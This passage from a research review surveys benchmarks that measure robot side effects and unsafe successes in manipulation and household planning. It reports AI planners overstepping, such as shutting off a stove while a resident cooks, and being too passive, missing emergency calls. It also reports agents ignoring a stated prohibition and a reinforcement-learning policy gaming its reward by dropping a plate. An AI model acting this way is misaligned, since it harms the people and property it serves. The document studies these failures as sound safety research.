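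### Whether a 5 mm nudge is harm

Fan and colleagues chose 5 mm to separate touching an object from pushing it, and they don't claim that every push does damage. A bowl in the middle of a table, for example, isn't damaged by moving 6 mm. Their force limit has a similar weakness, because it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for contact with people.

They therefore scored the same recordings again with different limits. The figures below are averages across policies.

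| Limits | Tabletop safety rate | Tabletop successes that broke a rule | Kitchen safety rate | Kitchen successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published limits | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 newtons | 60.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 newtons | 87.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 25.5% |
| Movement limit of 1 cm | 80.3% | 17.4% | 49.2% | 45.8% |
| Movement limit of 5 cm | 84.5% | 13.1% | 49.3% | 45.7% |
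| Tilt limit of 30° | 79.1% | 18.6% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| 500 newtons, 5 cm and 30° together | 94.9% | 2.4% | 81.8% | 19.0% |

When Fan and colleagues raised the movement limit from 5 mm to 5 cm, the share of tabletop episodes counted as unsafe fell from 21.9% to 15.5%. About three in ten of the unsafe tabletop episodes therefore involved nothing worse than a push of between 5 mm and 5 cm. In the kitchen, the same change made almost no difference because the movement rule applied to only a third of episodes and the robot rarely broke it.

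Force was a much bigger problem in the kitchen, where the robot exceeded the 200-newton limit in 40% of episodes. Raising that limit to 500 newtons reduced the share of episodes counted as unsafe from 51% to 23%. Tilt was the other common violation, occurring in 47% of the kitchen episodes where the tilt rule applied. No policy exceeded the joint limit in either setting.

The force readings are also the least reliable part of the score. On the tabletop, the force typically stayed above the limit for a single recorded step, or a twentieth of a second. The height of such a brief peak is partly an artefact of the simulator's time step. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps, the number of force violations fell by 64% on the tabletop and 30% in the kitchen. Even then, the fifteen most successful tabletop policies were unsafe in 10–22% of episodes,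 and 26–46% of kitchen successes broke a rule.

When all the limits are loosened together, side effects nearly disappear from successful tabletop episodes but remain in about a fifth of successful kitchen episodes. The loosened limits are very lenient, since a glass that moves 5 cm can fall off a counter, and Fan and colleagues describe 30° as the tilt at which a cup of water spills. The kitchen result is therefore good evidence of a real problem, while the tabletop result depends heavily on whether small pushes and brief contacts matter. Balaji and colleagues' simulated damage score partly avoids this question by setting tolerances for each object.

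Fan and colleagues report that the rankings change little when the limits are changed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order). But more than a third of the comparisons behind that average couldn't have changed, because no policy came near the limit. Excluding those comparisons lowers the average to 0.75. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed which policy ranked safest, or produced a tie for first place, in all four tabletop groups and in the kitchen. The rankings can separate good policies from poor ones but are a weak basis for calling any one policy the safest.

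Some violations may also come from the task. Fan and colleagues looked at 58 tasks on which at least three policies had succeeded. On 15 of them, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in at least 20% of its successes. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful episode. Perhaps the arm can't reach into the drawer without hard contact, or all the policies learned the same rough method. If the contact is unavoidable, changing the reward won't help, and the developer needs a different arm or a different rule.

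### Training a policy on the safety scores

The recordings can also help train a policy. Fan and colleagues took π0.5, a VLA model that almost always succeeds on one group of LIBERO tasks, and ran it eight times from each of 200 starting scenes. Of the 1,577 successful episodes, 202 broke a rule, almost always because the robot moved another object by more than 5 mm.

In 170 of these 202 cases, the same policy had also succeeded safely from the same starting scene. This suggests that the policy could usually do the task safely but did not do so consistently.

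The researchers paired safe and unsafe successes from the same scenes, which gave them 607 pairs, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. The method, direct preference optimization, minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{\beta\left[(L(e^{+})-L_0(e^{+}))-(L(e^{-})-L_0(e^{-}))\right]}\right)+\lambda L(e^{+}).$$

Here $e^{+}$ is the safe episode and $e^{-}$ is the unsafe one. $L$ measures how poorly the policy reproduces the movements in an episode, and $L_0$ is the same measure for the policy before this training. The first term falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe episode relative to the unsafe one. The second term keeps the policy close to the safe movements. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed.

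Averaged over three training runs, the safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, and the rate of unsafe success fell from 14.5% to 8.2%. The success rate barely changed, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Simply training on a random selection of safe successes worked less well, giving a safety rate of 86.0%, compared with 84.0% for a policy trained on successes chosen without regard to safety. That difference is only four episodes out of 200, with one training run per policy.

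The arm, camera and tasks were the same before and after, so the improvement is good evidence that training which ignores side effects was part of the cause. It is weaker evidence about damage in a home. Two tasks, both involving a bowl next to or on top of something else, accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes in the test. The policy mostly learned to stop nudging things in those tasks, and the researchers tested it only on new arrangements of the same ten tasks. Safety rates also varied across the three runs, at 88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5%.

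### A pilot on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also ran a small test with the SO-101, a low-cost physical robot arm. They trained a policy called SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations of putting packaged food and drinks in a box, then had it attempt the task 40 times.

The arm has no suitable force sensors, so one of the researchers watched the videos and judged whether another object visibly moved and whether the target slipped or fell before its intended release. The robot succeeded 26 times, and four of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the item slipped or dropped early but still ended up in the box. In one of them, another object also moved.

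Four out of 26 is 15%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. The pilot still shows that unsafe successes also happen on a real robot. It also suggests that the simulator may make objects too easy to hold. The item slipped or fell in six of the 28 attempts in which the real robot lifted it, while no policy broke the slip rule in any simulated tabletop episode. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because a visible slide can be much smaller than the 2 cm drop the simulated rule requires.

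### Rules about the order of events

A limit on force or movement can't express a rule such as "don't touch a clean bowl after touching raw meat". *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also re-scores unchanged tasks, but with rules about the order of events. For example, the robot must not release an object until it is fully inside the cabinet, and if the robot bumps a door while closing it, it must back off and open the door again.

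One study tested seven policies on 50 RoboCasa-365 tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks. It divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, instead of counting unsafe episodes. A robot that releases twenty objects and drops one therefore scores better than a robot that releases two and drops one.

In the kitchen, the violation rate rose from about 0.03 per occasion in short tasks to about 0.075 in long ones. Failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times the rate of successful ones, depending on the policy, which again suggests clumsiness. Tasks that involved plating and serving food were an exception, with about 0.10 violations per occasion in successful episodes compared with 0.06 in all episodes. Rough handling seems to have been more common when the robot finished these tasks, as one would expect if it were a shortcut.

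On LIBERO, more successful policies had fewer violations per occasion, with a correlation of −0.99. In the kitchen, the correlation was +0.66, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. However, the kitchen correlation is based on only five policies and isn't statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that neither their study nor *SafeVLA-Bench* found that more successful policies were safer in the kitchen.

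Order rules can also count violations against a policy that are caused by the way a task is set up. The raw-food rule produced more than one violation per occasion, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the tasks, which are scripted so that contamination occurs.

### New tasks and the problem of inaction

Other researchers write new tasks in which a careless robot is likely to cause side effects. This lets them control the hazards, but the success rates can't be compared with the ones that developers already publish.

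*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 household tasks for a single robot arm. In some, the robot has to put the lid on a container before moving it. In others, it must avoid spilling simulated liquid from a container. The researchers trained four VLA models only on successful, safe demonstrations, but 6–21% of each model's successes still broke a rule. The models also succeeded much less often than on the older benchmarks, with safe success rates of 7.5% to 29.8%.

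*ManiGuard* shows clearly how inaction can look like safety. Before this training, three of the models appeared to be safe in 78–83% of episodes while completing almost no tasks. In between half and four-fifths of those safe episodes, the robot never touched any object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate in two:

$$P(\text{violation})=P(\text{contact})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{contact})$$

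For π0.5, training raised the contact rate from 41% to 84% and lowered the violation rate after contact from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate fell only from about 22% to 18%, which greatly understates the improvement. For SmolVLA, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37% even though the robot became safer after contact. Inaction doesn't explain the safety rates in *SafeVLA-Bench*. Fan and colleagues found that every policy avoided all contact in at most 7.2% of its episodes in the kitchen and in each tabletop group.

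Adding more of the same safe demonstrations didn't close the gap in *ManiGuard*, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a similar result on different tasks. Its software automatically generates hazardous scenes and demonstrations in which the robot avoids collisions. Training on more varied data made the policies safer, but they still chose poor paths and got some task requirements wrong. Because the success rate includes safety, a low score can mean either that the robot failed the task or that it completed the task unsafely.

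*VLA-Arena* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, has 170 tasks across four subjects, one of which is safety. According to Fan and colleagues, each task includes safety rules, and the benchmark adds up a cost for violations during the episode, whereas the severity index in *SafeVLA-Bench* is based only on the worst moment.

The percentages from these benchmarks can't be compared directly because the rules and tasks differ. However, on both re-scored old tasks and purpose-built ones, some policies complete a task while breaking a safety rule, and *ManiGuard* found this even in policies trained only on safe demonstrations.

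### Putting a hazard in the robot's path

Ordinary benchmark scenes may contain nothing fragile or dangerous where the arm moves, so they can make a policy look safer than it is. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one hazard to each LIBERO scene and searched for the place where it would cause the most trouble. Their team overlaps with the one behind SafeVLA.

The method first records a normal run to find where the gripper travels, closes and shakes back and forth. It then places an object in one of those areas, checks that the task is still possible, and runs the policy again. If the robot doesn't cause the intended harm, the method moves the object closer to the gripper's path or to where the gripper closed, and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same. The harms include damage to belongings, misuse of dangerous items and damage to the robot itself.

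On average, the six policies caused the intended harm in 64.9% (OpenVLA) to 95.5% (π0.5) of episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA was often too poor at the task to cause harm in scenes where one event had to follow another, so its low rate doesn't mean it was more careful. In most of the unsafe episodes, the robot finished the task or at least handled the right objects, so it was not moving at random. In some scenes, however, the hazard drew the robot away from its task, and the robot almost never completed it.

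These rates show that the policies mostly follow the path they learned even when something is in the way. A person who leaves a glass on a usually empty part of the counter creates the same situation by accident. The rates don't estimate how often a robot would hit a knife or a vase in a home, because the program chose positions where a collision was likely.

Zhang and colleagues used the recordings to train a monitor that tracks the policy's internal signals and intervenes when it detects danger. The monitor reduced the rate of harm by up to 59.5%, with a modest effect on ordinary tasks.

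### Rooms without people

The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, so its safety rate covers only objects, furniture and the robot. A robot could swing a pan through the space where someone would normally stand without breaking a rule. Fan and colleagues recorded the gripper's speed and acceleration but left them out of the score. A fast movement that is harmless in an empty kitchen is dangerous next to a child, and the recordings can't be used to tell these cases apart.

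People also move things and get in the way, but the policies in these tests never had to respond to that. *LIBERO-Safety* lists unpredictable human behaviour among the things it can't capture, along with real contact forces and delays in the robot's hardware. Re-scoring old recordings can measure only what happened in the original scene, so testing whether a robot stops when someone reaches across the counter requires a new scene with a person in it.

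## Side effects of plans made by language models

A robot whose arm never bumps into anything can still cause harm by taking the wrong steps or taking them in the wrong order. It might cook dinner without spilling anything but leave the stove on. In many household robots, a language model chooses the steps, so researchers also test the model by itself. In these tests, the model picks actions such as "open the cabinet" or "wipe the plate", and the simulator carries them out.

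### Scoring the process and scoring the end state

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a plate. The plate is stained, but it is in a cabinet, so the robot can't see the stain until it opens the door. The episode ends with the apple on a clean plate whether the robot wipes the plate before or after putting the apple on it. A check of the final state therefore passes both plans, although only wiping the plate first keeps the apple off the dirt.

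IS-Bench therefore ties each safety condition $g$ to the risky action that makes it matter. Suppose the robot takes that action at step $t$, when the room is in state $s_t$, and the episode ends in state $s_{\text{end}}$. The possible checks are:

- for a precaution needed beforehand, $g(s_t)$ must be true;
- for a precaution needed afterwards, $g(s_{t'})$ must be true at some later step $t'>t$;
- for a check of the final state only, $g(s_{\text{end}})$ must be true.

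In the apple example, $g$ is "the plate has no stains". It is false when the robot puts the apple down and true at the end, so only a check at step $t$ catches the mistake.

A final-state check can catch a stove left on if it covers the stove. About three-quarters of the risks in IS-Bench call for a precaution afterwards, and a thorough final check would probably catch many of them. But it would miss the dirty plate no matter how many objects it covered. Lu and colleagues add that if a kitchen catches fire, the final state doesn't show whether the robot failed to move the flammable objects or failed to turn off the burner.

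### Safe success in IS-Bench

IS-Bench has 161 scenarios based on household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, with 388 risks in total. GPT-4o drafted a list of safety principles, which the researchers cut to 30. They then looked for tasks that already involved a risk and added objects, such as a bottle of oil on the stove, to create other risks. A person ran a reference plan for each task in the simulator to confirm that a robot could do it safely. At each step, the model being tested receives images of the room from five fixed cameras and chooses one of 18 actions.

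The researchers tested 16 models with three prompts. One contained a general reminder to consider hazards, another an instruction to list the risks before planning, and the third the exact safety conditions. The table below covers five of the larger models, and each cell gives the success rate followed by the safe success rate.

| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact conditions given |
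|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3%, 33.8% | 53.8%, 33.8% | 76.3%, 67.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8%, 42.5% | 75.0%, 52.5% | 66.2%, 58.8% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76.3%, 38.8% | 56.3%, 33.8% | 83.8%, 66.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4%, 32.3% | 52.2%, 28.0% | 72.1%, 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5%, 27.3% | 49.1%, 29.8% | 57.1%, 45.3% |

When given the general reminder, GPT-4o omitted a precaution in 58% of the tasks it completed. The models did worst on precautions needed beforehand. GPT-4o took 17% of these and 82% of those needed afterwards.

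Asking the models to first list the risks raised the share of precautions taken beforehand by an average of 19 percentage points. It also lowered their task success. Lu and colleagues report an average drop of 9.4%, though the figures in their table give about 12 percentage points. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, and the average safe success rate across all 16 models went from 21.6% to 21.3%. Gemini-2.5-pro was an exception, as its safe success rate rose by ten points.

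Giving the models the exact conditions worked much better and doubled GPT-4o's safe success rate. This resembles the test of adding a penalty for the broken glass while keeping the same robot. The model could already carry out most of the precautions, so much of the harm came from what the instruction left out. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks. As evidence, drawing boxes around the visible objects raised the share of risks that models could name in advance by 13.5% on average. Exact conditions are hard to provide at home, because the owner would have to list every precaution, which is much of the planning the robot is meant to do.

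The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Some of the rules are also debatable. One requires the robot to thaw frozen food before cooking it, but a user who likes to cook chips from frozen wouldn't consider skipping that step a side effect. The gap between success and safe success therefore probably overstates the harm somewhat.

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) includes long tasks that, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), contain a risky step within a longer plan. LLM-Planner, a planning program using GPT-4, completed 14% of these tasks safely and 14% unsafely, and left 72% unfinished. Half of the tasks it completed were done unsafely, roughly the same share as in IS-Bench, but it completed so few that the comparison is weak.

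### When the robot intervenes too much

In IS-Bench, nothing in the room changes unless the robot acts, and the robot has no deadline for turning off the stove. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated residents, faulty sensors and hazards that grow over time. Its robot can also read the home's sensors, look through the home's cameras and control the appliances.

Four of the 20 tasks begin with the same smoke alarm. The cause may be a pan of oil about to ignite, a pan already on fire, a resident cooking, or a faulty sensor. In the first case, the oil catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm unless the robot turns off the stove. If a resident is cooking, the stove must stay on throughout, so a robot that turns it off and back on fails even though the final state is correct.

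ElMallah and colleagues ran six models twice on each task. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each run. Of the 122 failed episodes across all six models, 42 included an action that the task prohibited, such as calling emergency services to a false alarm, and 16 lacked a required action. Astra turned off the stove about half a second after the alarm, both when there was a fire and when a resident was cooking. It did this before looking through any camera, and it identified the resident about 15 seconds later.

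In this case the side effect came from an attempt to prevent harm. Whether it should count as a failure is less clear, because preventing a fire is worth interrupting a meal. ElMallah and colleagues count it because the resident is present and the robot has time to look before acting. They acknowledge that their scoring treats an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency alike, so the number of failures doesn't measure harm.

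In another test, run once per model, the models saw a cost for each action. Astra's total cost fell, but it passed 10 tasks instead of 12. In one task it left the laundry in the dryer and told the resident, calling this "the best inexpensive option". As with a penalty on disturbance, the lowest-cost response was sometimes to leave the job undone.

#### Ten more homes

Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, seemed much more restrained. It took no prohibited action in the two main runs, which both used the same simulated house. But it was also too passive. Across all its tests in that house, it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the water for a real leak.

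The researchers then ran Gemma once in each of ten further homes, on the tasks that a scripted robot with full knowledge of the simulation could complete there. It passed 73 of 174 (42.0%), compared with 60.3% on the same mix of tasks in the main house. It made prohibited interventions in 15 episodes. It turned off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran that task.

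Testing in a single home can mislead because repeating a task there doesn't vary things that may cause the failure, such as the layout, the lighting and the view from each camera. In 19 of the 20 tasks, the two main runs started from the same scene, so they differed only in the randomness of the model's replies. Counting the main house, Gemma interrupted the cook in seven of nine homes. A developer who tested in only one of those homes, picked at random, would have a two-in-nine chance of missing this failure.

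Small details of a home also affected ordinary chores. In two of the homes, the robot had to fetch a mug from an office that was too dark for the object-recognition program to detect the mug. In one of these homes, Gemma searched its images 31 times before switching on the light, and then put the mug on the wrong table.

The main house may also have been unusually favourable. The researchers designed it by hand for the benchmark, whereas they built the other homes from real apartment plans. Even in the main house, changes to its input led Gemma to disturb the cook. It turned off the stove while the cook was using it when the researchers showed it the cost of each action, and it interrupted the cooking again when they gave it lists of detected objects instead of images.

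The comparison covers one model with one run per home and task, so chance explains some of the individual differences. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because forty passes in the main house became failures in other homes, while only eight failures became passes.

### When the instruction mentions the obstacle

The results from IS-Bench suggest that a planner mostly takes a precaution once someone names it. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that naming the precaution doesn't always work. They tested coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing and running programs. The tasks came from SafeLIBERO, which *SafeDojo* also used, and each had a household item, such as a wine bottle or a mug, as an obstacle. The prompt told the agent not to touch the obstacle, and the researchers counted a violation if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm.

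Each row covers 320 episodes. "Skills" means that the agent could reuse stored routines and call on a VLA model for grasping.

| Agent | Success | Obstacle not moved | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 31.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills and obstacle checks | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
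| GPT-6 Astra with skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills and obstacle checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The agents with skills moved the obstacle in 56% and 66% of episodes. When the obstacle stood beside the target, they moved it in more than 80%. The 1 mm limit is a fifth of the limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*, so some of these movements were probably harmless. The agents without skills moved the obstacle less often, partly because they failed before reaching it.

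Xu and colleagues argue that the agents understood the rule but didn't prioritize it. In one episode, the agent mentioned the wine bottle in its written reasoning, but its program then moved the gripper straight through it. They suggest that a rule stated at the start loses influence as tens of thousands of words and images pile up during the episode, though they didn't test this separately.

The stored skills seem to be part of the problem, because the agent had learned them in scenes without obstacles and replayed them when a task looked familiar. As Li and colleagues describe, a skill usually has to pass a test before an agent stores it. If the test checks only whether the task succeeded, the skill library fills up with careless routines, just as a set of careless demonstrations would.

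The agents may also have lacked a way to follow the rule. In the version with obstacle checks, a vision program draws a box around each object, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. A separate program rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent has to try again. If the obstacle is next to the target, the gripper approaches the target from the side farthest from the obstacle. Route checks alone raised the share of episodes in which Astra left the obstacle in place from 34% to 80%, and grasp checks alone raised it to 49%.

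These checks add geometric information as well as blocking actions, so their success doesn't show that the agent's priorities were at fault. Xu and colleagues also don't report a run without the prohibition, which would show whether it reduced collisions at all. They cite *IS-Bench* for the claim that adding a safety requirement to the prompt doesn't change behaviour, but in that paper, giving GPT-4o the exact safety conditions roughly doubled how often it completed tasks safely.

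The two results are compatible if an instruction helps mainly when the robot already has an action that carries it out. In IS-Bench, "wipe the plate" is one of the actions the planner can choose, whereas in SafeLIBERO the agent had to work out how to get around the bottle. A developer whose robot ignores such an instruction should look at the planner's tools before rewording the prompt. Retraining may also help, because the VLA model that did the grasping was not trained to avoid obstacles.

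The failure also occurred on a real arm with two obstacles on the table. The GPT-5.5 agent avoided both obstacles in 45% of 40 trials without the checks, and in 82.5% with them.

### What simplified contact hides

In IS-Bench, the planner orders the robot to put a plate on a table, and a built-in routine carries out the action. GPT-4o generated the benchmark's safety principles from a prompt that excluded risks affecting only the robot, such as collisions. Nine of the 30 principles, including one about handling glass without too much force, are not used to score the robot's actions. IS-Bench tests those nine only by asking the planner which risks it foresees. In SafeAgentBench, the robot pours by turning the held object upside down.

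The robot in *HomeLoop* moves kinematically, meaning the program sets its position directly instead of calculating the forces on it. The simulator also identifies objects for the robot, unless they are too small, too dark or mostly hidden. A perfect score would therefore show that the robot chose acceptable steps, but not that a real arm could carry them out without breaking anything. *SafeHarness* measures contact, but only with designated obstacles, so an agent could knock over something else and still count as safe.

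Simplified contact can also make cautious plans look better than they are. Moving a bottle of oil away from the stove carries no risk of a spill in a simulator where the robot never drops it. Suppose that a real robot drops or spills 2% of the things it handles. A plan with five extra handling steps then has a $1-0.98^5$, or nearly 10%, chance of causing an accident that the shorter plan avoids. The extra handling is worth the risk if it prevents a fire, but perhaps not if it only keeps the counter tidy. A developer can't tell which precautions are worth the risk from a test without realistic contact.

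## Simulated damage and trials on real robots

Most of the scores described so far treat a mug that a robot knocks over the same whether or not it breaks. *OopsieVerse*, which Balaji and colleagues presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, estimates the damage. It combines DamageSim, the add-on for OmniGibson and RoboCasa, with OopsieBench, a set of 32 household tasks. The researchers also ran two of their policies on a real arm to see whether damage avoidance learned in simulation carried over.

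### How DamageSim scores damage

DamageSim gives each object and the robot a health of 100. At every step of the simulation, it subtracts any mechanical, thermal or liquid damage. An object with a health of 0 is completely damaged. An object with several parts, such as a cabinet with doors, has the health of its most damaged part.

An object's health never recovers. Under the penalty Ni and colleagues used, a robot could earn back most of its loss by returning a chair to its place, but it can't repair a cracked glass. Damage doesn't change the simulated physics, so a glass with no health left keeps its shape and the robot can go on carrying it.

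For mechanical damage, DamageSim splits each contact force on a part in two. One component points along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and is large when something knocks or drops the part. The other is at right angles to it, and is large when something squeezes or presses the part without moving it. Adding up the sizes of these components over all points of contact gives $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. The damage in one step is

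$$d=\Lambda\,\max(0,\;\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to knocks and to squeezing, $E$ is the load it can bear without harm, and $\Lambda$ is the health it loses for each unit of load beyond that.

An invented glass has $E=20$ and $\Lambda=5$, and an invented tin has $E=100$ and $\Lambda=1$. Both have $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. A knock with $F_\parallel=25$ and $F_\perp=10$ puts a load of 30 on either object. The glass loses $5\times(30-20)=50$ points of health, and the tin loses nothing. A harder knock, with $F_\parallel=115$ and the same $F_\perp$, produces a load of 120. The formula gives 500 points of damage for the glass, which destroys it, and 20 for the tin.

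Balaji and colleagues gave their wine glass a limit of 15 and a $\Lambda$ of 100, so a load of 16 destroys it in a single step. Their box of crackers has a limit of 200 and a $\Lambda$ of 1, so destroying it in a single step takes a load of 300. *SafeVLA-Bench*, by contrast, applies the same limit of 200 newtons to everything.

The other two formulas have the same form. A laptop loses 5 points per step for every simulated drop of liquid touching it beyond the first 20. The robot loses 1 point per step for every degree above 40 °C. Both formulas work only in OmniGibson, so the RoboCasa version covers only mechanical damage.

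None of the formulas accounts for how long a step lasts, so the same settings can mean different amounts of damage in two simulators, as they can with ManiSkill-HAB's running total of force.

### GR00T on OopsieBench

Most OopsieBench tasks have an easy solution that risks damage and a more careful one that doesn't. For example, a robot can shove a cereal box onto a crowded shelf and knock bottles off, or make room by pushing something sturdy. Other tasks include pouring water next to a laptop and adding wood to a lit fire.

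The researchers tested GR00T, a VLA model from NVIDIA, without training it further on these tasks. A run counts as safe only if DamageSim registers no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OmniGibson** | | | |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Light wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
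| **RoboCasa** | | | |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | about 22 |

The paper gives the last health figure as 0.2192. This is probably a fraction of 1 rather than a score out of 100, because the average can't be below 8 out of 100 if 8% of the runs caused no damage. The paper also reports 30 runs per task, but every rate is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 runs better.

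Across the eight tasks, GR00T completed the task in 60% of runs on average, and did so safely in 11%. The gap is widest for the microwave door. The model had one of its highest completion rates on this task, but nearly all the completed runs caused damage.

There is no gap when the robot moves an item from the counter to the microwave, but this doesn't mean that GR00T was careful. The successful fifth of runs kept a health of 100, so for the average to be 29, the failed runs must have averaged about 12:

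$$0.2\times100+0.8\times11.6\approx29.3$$

The robot did nearly all its damage in attempts that failed, which looks like clumsiness. A developer needs both the average health and the safe success rate to notice this.

π0, an older VLA model, did worse on the four RoboCasa tasks. It completed 17.5% of runs and none of them safely.

These rates depend heavily on the settings. In the door, microwave and stove tasks, the expected damage is to the robot or the appliance, not to crockery. A steady load of more than 70 newtons, about a third of the ceiling in *SafeVLA-Bench*, harms the robot. The robot's heat limit is roughly the temperature of a hot bath, so it is difficult to light wood safely. The low average health suggests that many loads were well above the limits or lasted a long time. However, Balaji and colleagues don't report how the rates would change with other limits, and changing the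 limits made a large difference in *SafeVLA-Bench*.

### Whether robots inherit people's care

One objection to blaming the reward is that VLA models learn mainly from demonstrations. People are careful with their own belongings and have no incentive to knock over a vase, so a robot that copies them should be careful too.

Balaji and colleagues tested how carefully operators handled objects in recordings. Operators steered a simulated robot to shelve a cereal box, pick up an egg, add firewood to a fireplace, pour water and wipe a counter. They saw only the usual video in half of the recordings, while in the other half they also saw a health bar for each object, and damaged objects could turn red. The paper's table lists 60 or 90 recordings per task and 360 in total, but the text gives totals of 90 and 450 in different places.

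The researchers then trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the recordings;
- only those made without health bars;
- only those made with health bars;
- all the recordings except those in which any object's health fell below 95;
- all the recordings with individual moments cut out if significant damage followed within eight steps.

Each policy ran 30 times per task, with the positions and sizes of the objects varied. A run counted as safe if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed at 95 or above.

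In the counter-wiping task, the policy trained on all the recordings completed every run, but only 35% of the runs were safe. The expected damage in this task is to the robot itself, from pressing too hard. An operator watching a video sees the dirt disappear but can't feel the pressure. Operators may also miss damage outside the picture, such as a wine bottle that falls behind the furniture. People can be careful only about what they notice, so the recordings don't fully reflect the care they normally take.

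All three ways of using the damage scores in training produced policies that completed more runs safely, with little loss in overall completion. On the shelving task, the policy trained without health bars kept pushing towards fragile objects, while the one trained on recordings without damage moved towards a paper bag instead.

The comparison between operators with and without health bars is weaker evidence than the filtering result. Balaji and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how they were instructed or which condition came first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Filtering avoids this problem because it only removes recordings from the full set, and the policy trained on the remaining recordings caused less damage despite having fewer examples.

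Filtering out individual moments keeps more of the data but can miss the cause of an accident. If the robot leaves a bottle at the edge of a shelf and it falls 20 steps later, the careless placement stays in the data. Filtering out whole recordings removes the mistake, but also everything the operator did well.

Careful recordings don't guarantee a careful robot either. In *SafeDojo*, robots trained on collision-free demonstrations still had collisions. Careless behavior can therefore come from the recordings themselves or from how the robot copies them.

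A company that records demonstrations on real robots doesn't have a simulator's health bars, though force sensors could provide some of the same information. Recordings of people doing chores with their own hands may show more careful handling, because people can feel what they touch. But video doesn't record the force of their touch, so a robot may not be able to learn it.

### Adding damage to the reward

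DamageSim can also provide a damage penalty for reinforcement learning. Balaji and colleagues tried this on three tasks. They multiplied the total damage in each step by a weight and subtracted the result from the task reward.

| Task | Starting point | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate | Training from scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
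| Move a glass of water | A policy that had copied 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe | 20% | 100% |
| Shelve a cereal box | A policy trained on recordings made without health bars | 13% | 33% |

The plate task is the clearest example of a reward causing damage. The robot starts out holding the plate above the counter. The task reward is the negative distance to the target, plus a large bonus for success. With this reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that reduced the distance quickly.

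In an invented example, the plate starts 0.3 metres above its target and the simulator takes ten steps per second. A robot that lowers the plate evenly over three seconds spends 30 steps at an average distance of 0.15 metres and loses 4.5 points. A robot that drops the plate loses only about 0.5 points, because the fall takes about a quarter of a second, and it also collects its bonus sooner. Dropping the plate therefore scores better under this reward, and more training would not teach the robot to put it down gently.

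Adding the damage penalty, with a weight of 2, changed this behaviour without changing the robot or what it could sense, so lack of ability can't explain the drops. The case also fits the definition of specification gaming, because the designer wanted the robot to place the plate but the reward favoured dropping it.

Unlike the robot in Ni and colleagues' kitchens, this one didn't learn to give up, even though the penalty applied from the first step of training. This is probably because it already held the plate and the distance reward guided every movement, so it didn't have to learn to find and pick up an object while being penalized for its mistakes.

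The other two results are less clear because they compare a policy before and after further training, with no control policy that received the same extra training without the penalty. The water task is also simple because the hand stays closed and the policy only chooses where to move it.

The cereal box policy generates each movement by gradually refining random noise. The researchers left the policy unchanged and trained a small network to choose the starting noise. This method can only select movements the original policy could already produce, which may be why the safe completion rate reached only 33%.

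### The same tasks on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues trained two policies in OmniGibson for each of two tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water. One policy copied recordings made without health bars, and the other copied only recordings in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. The researchers then ran the policies on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, without further training.

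Each policy attempted each task ten times. Pouring succeeded if at least 10 ml of water reached the cup. A trial counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot toppled a fragile object or spilled water on the laptop.

| | Trained without damage readings | Trained on damage-filtered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
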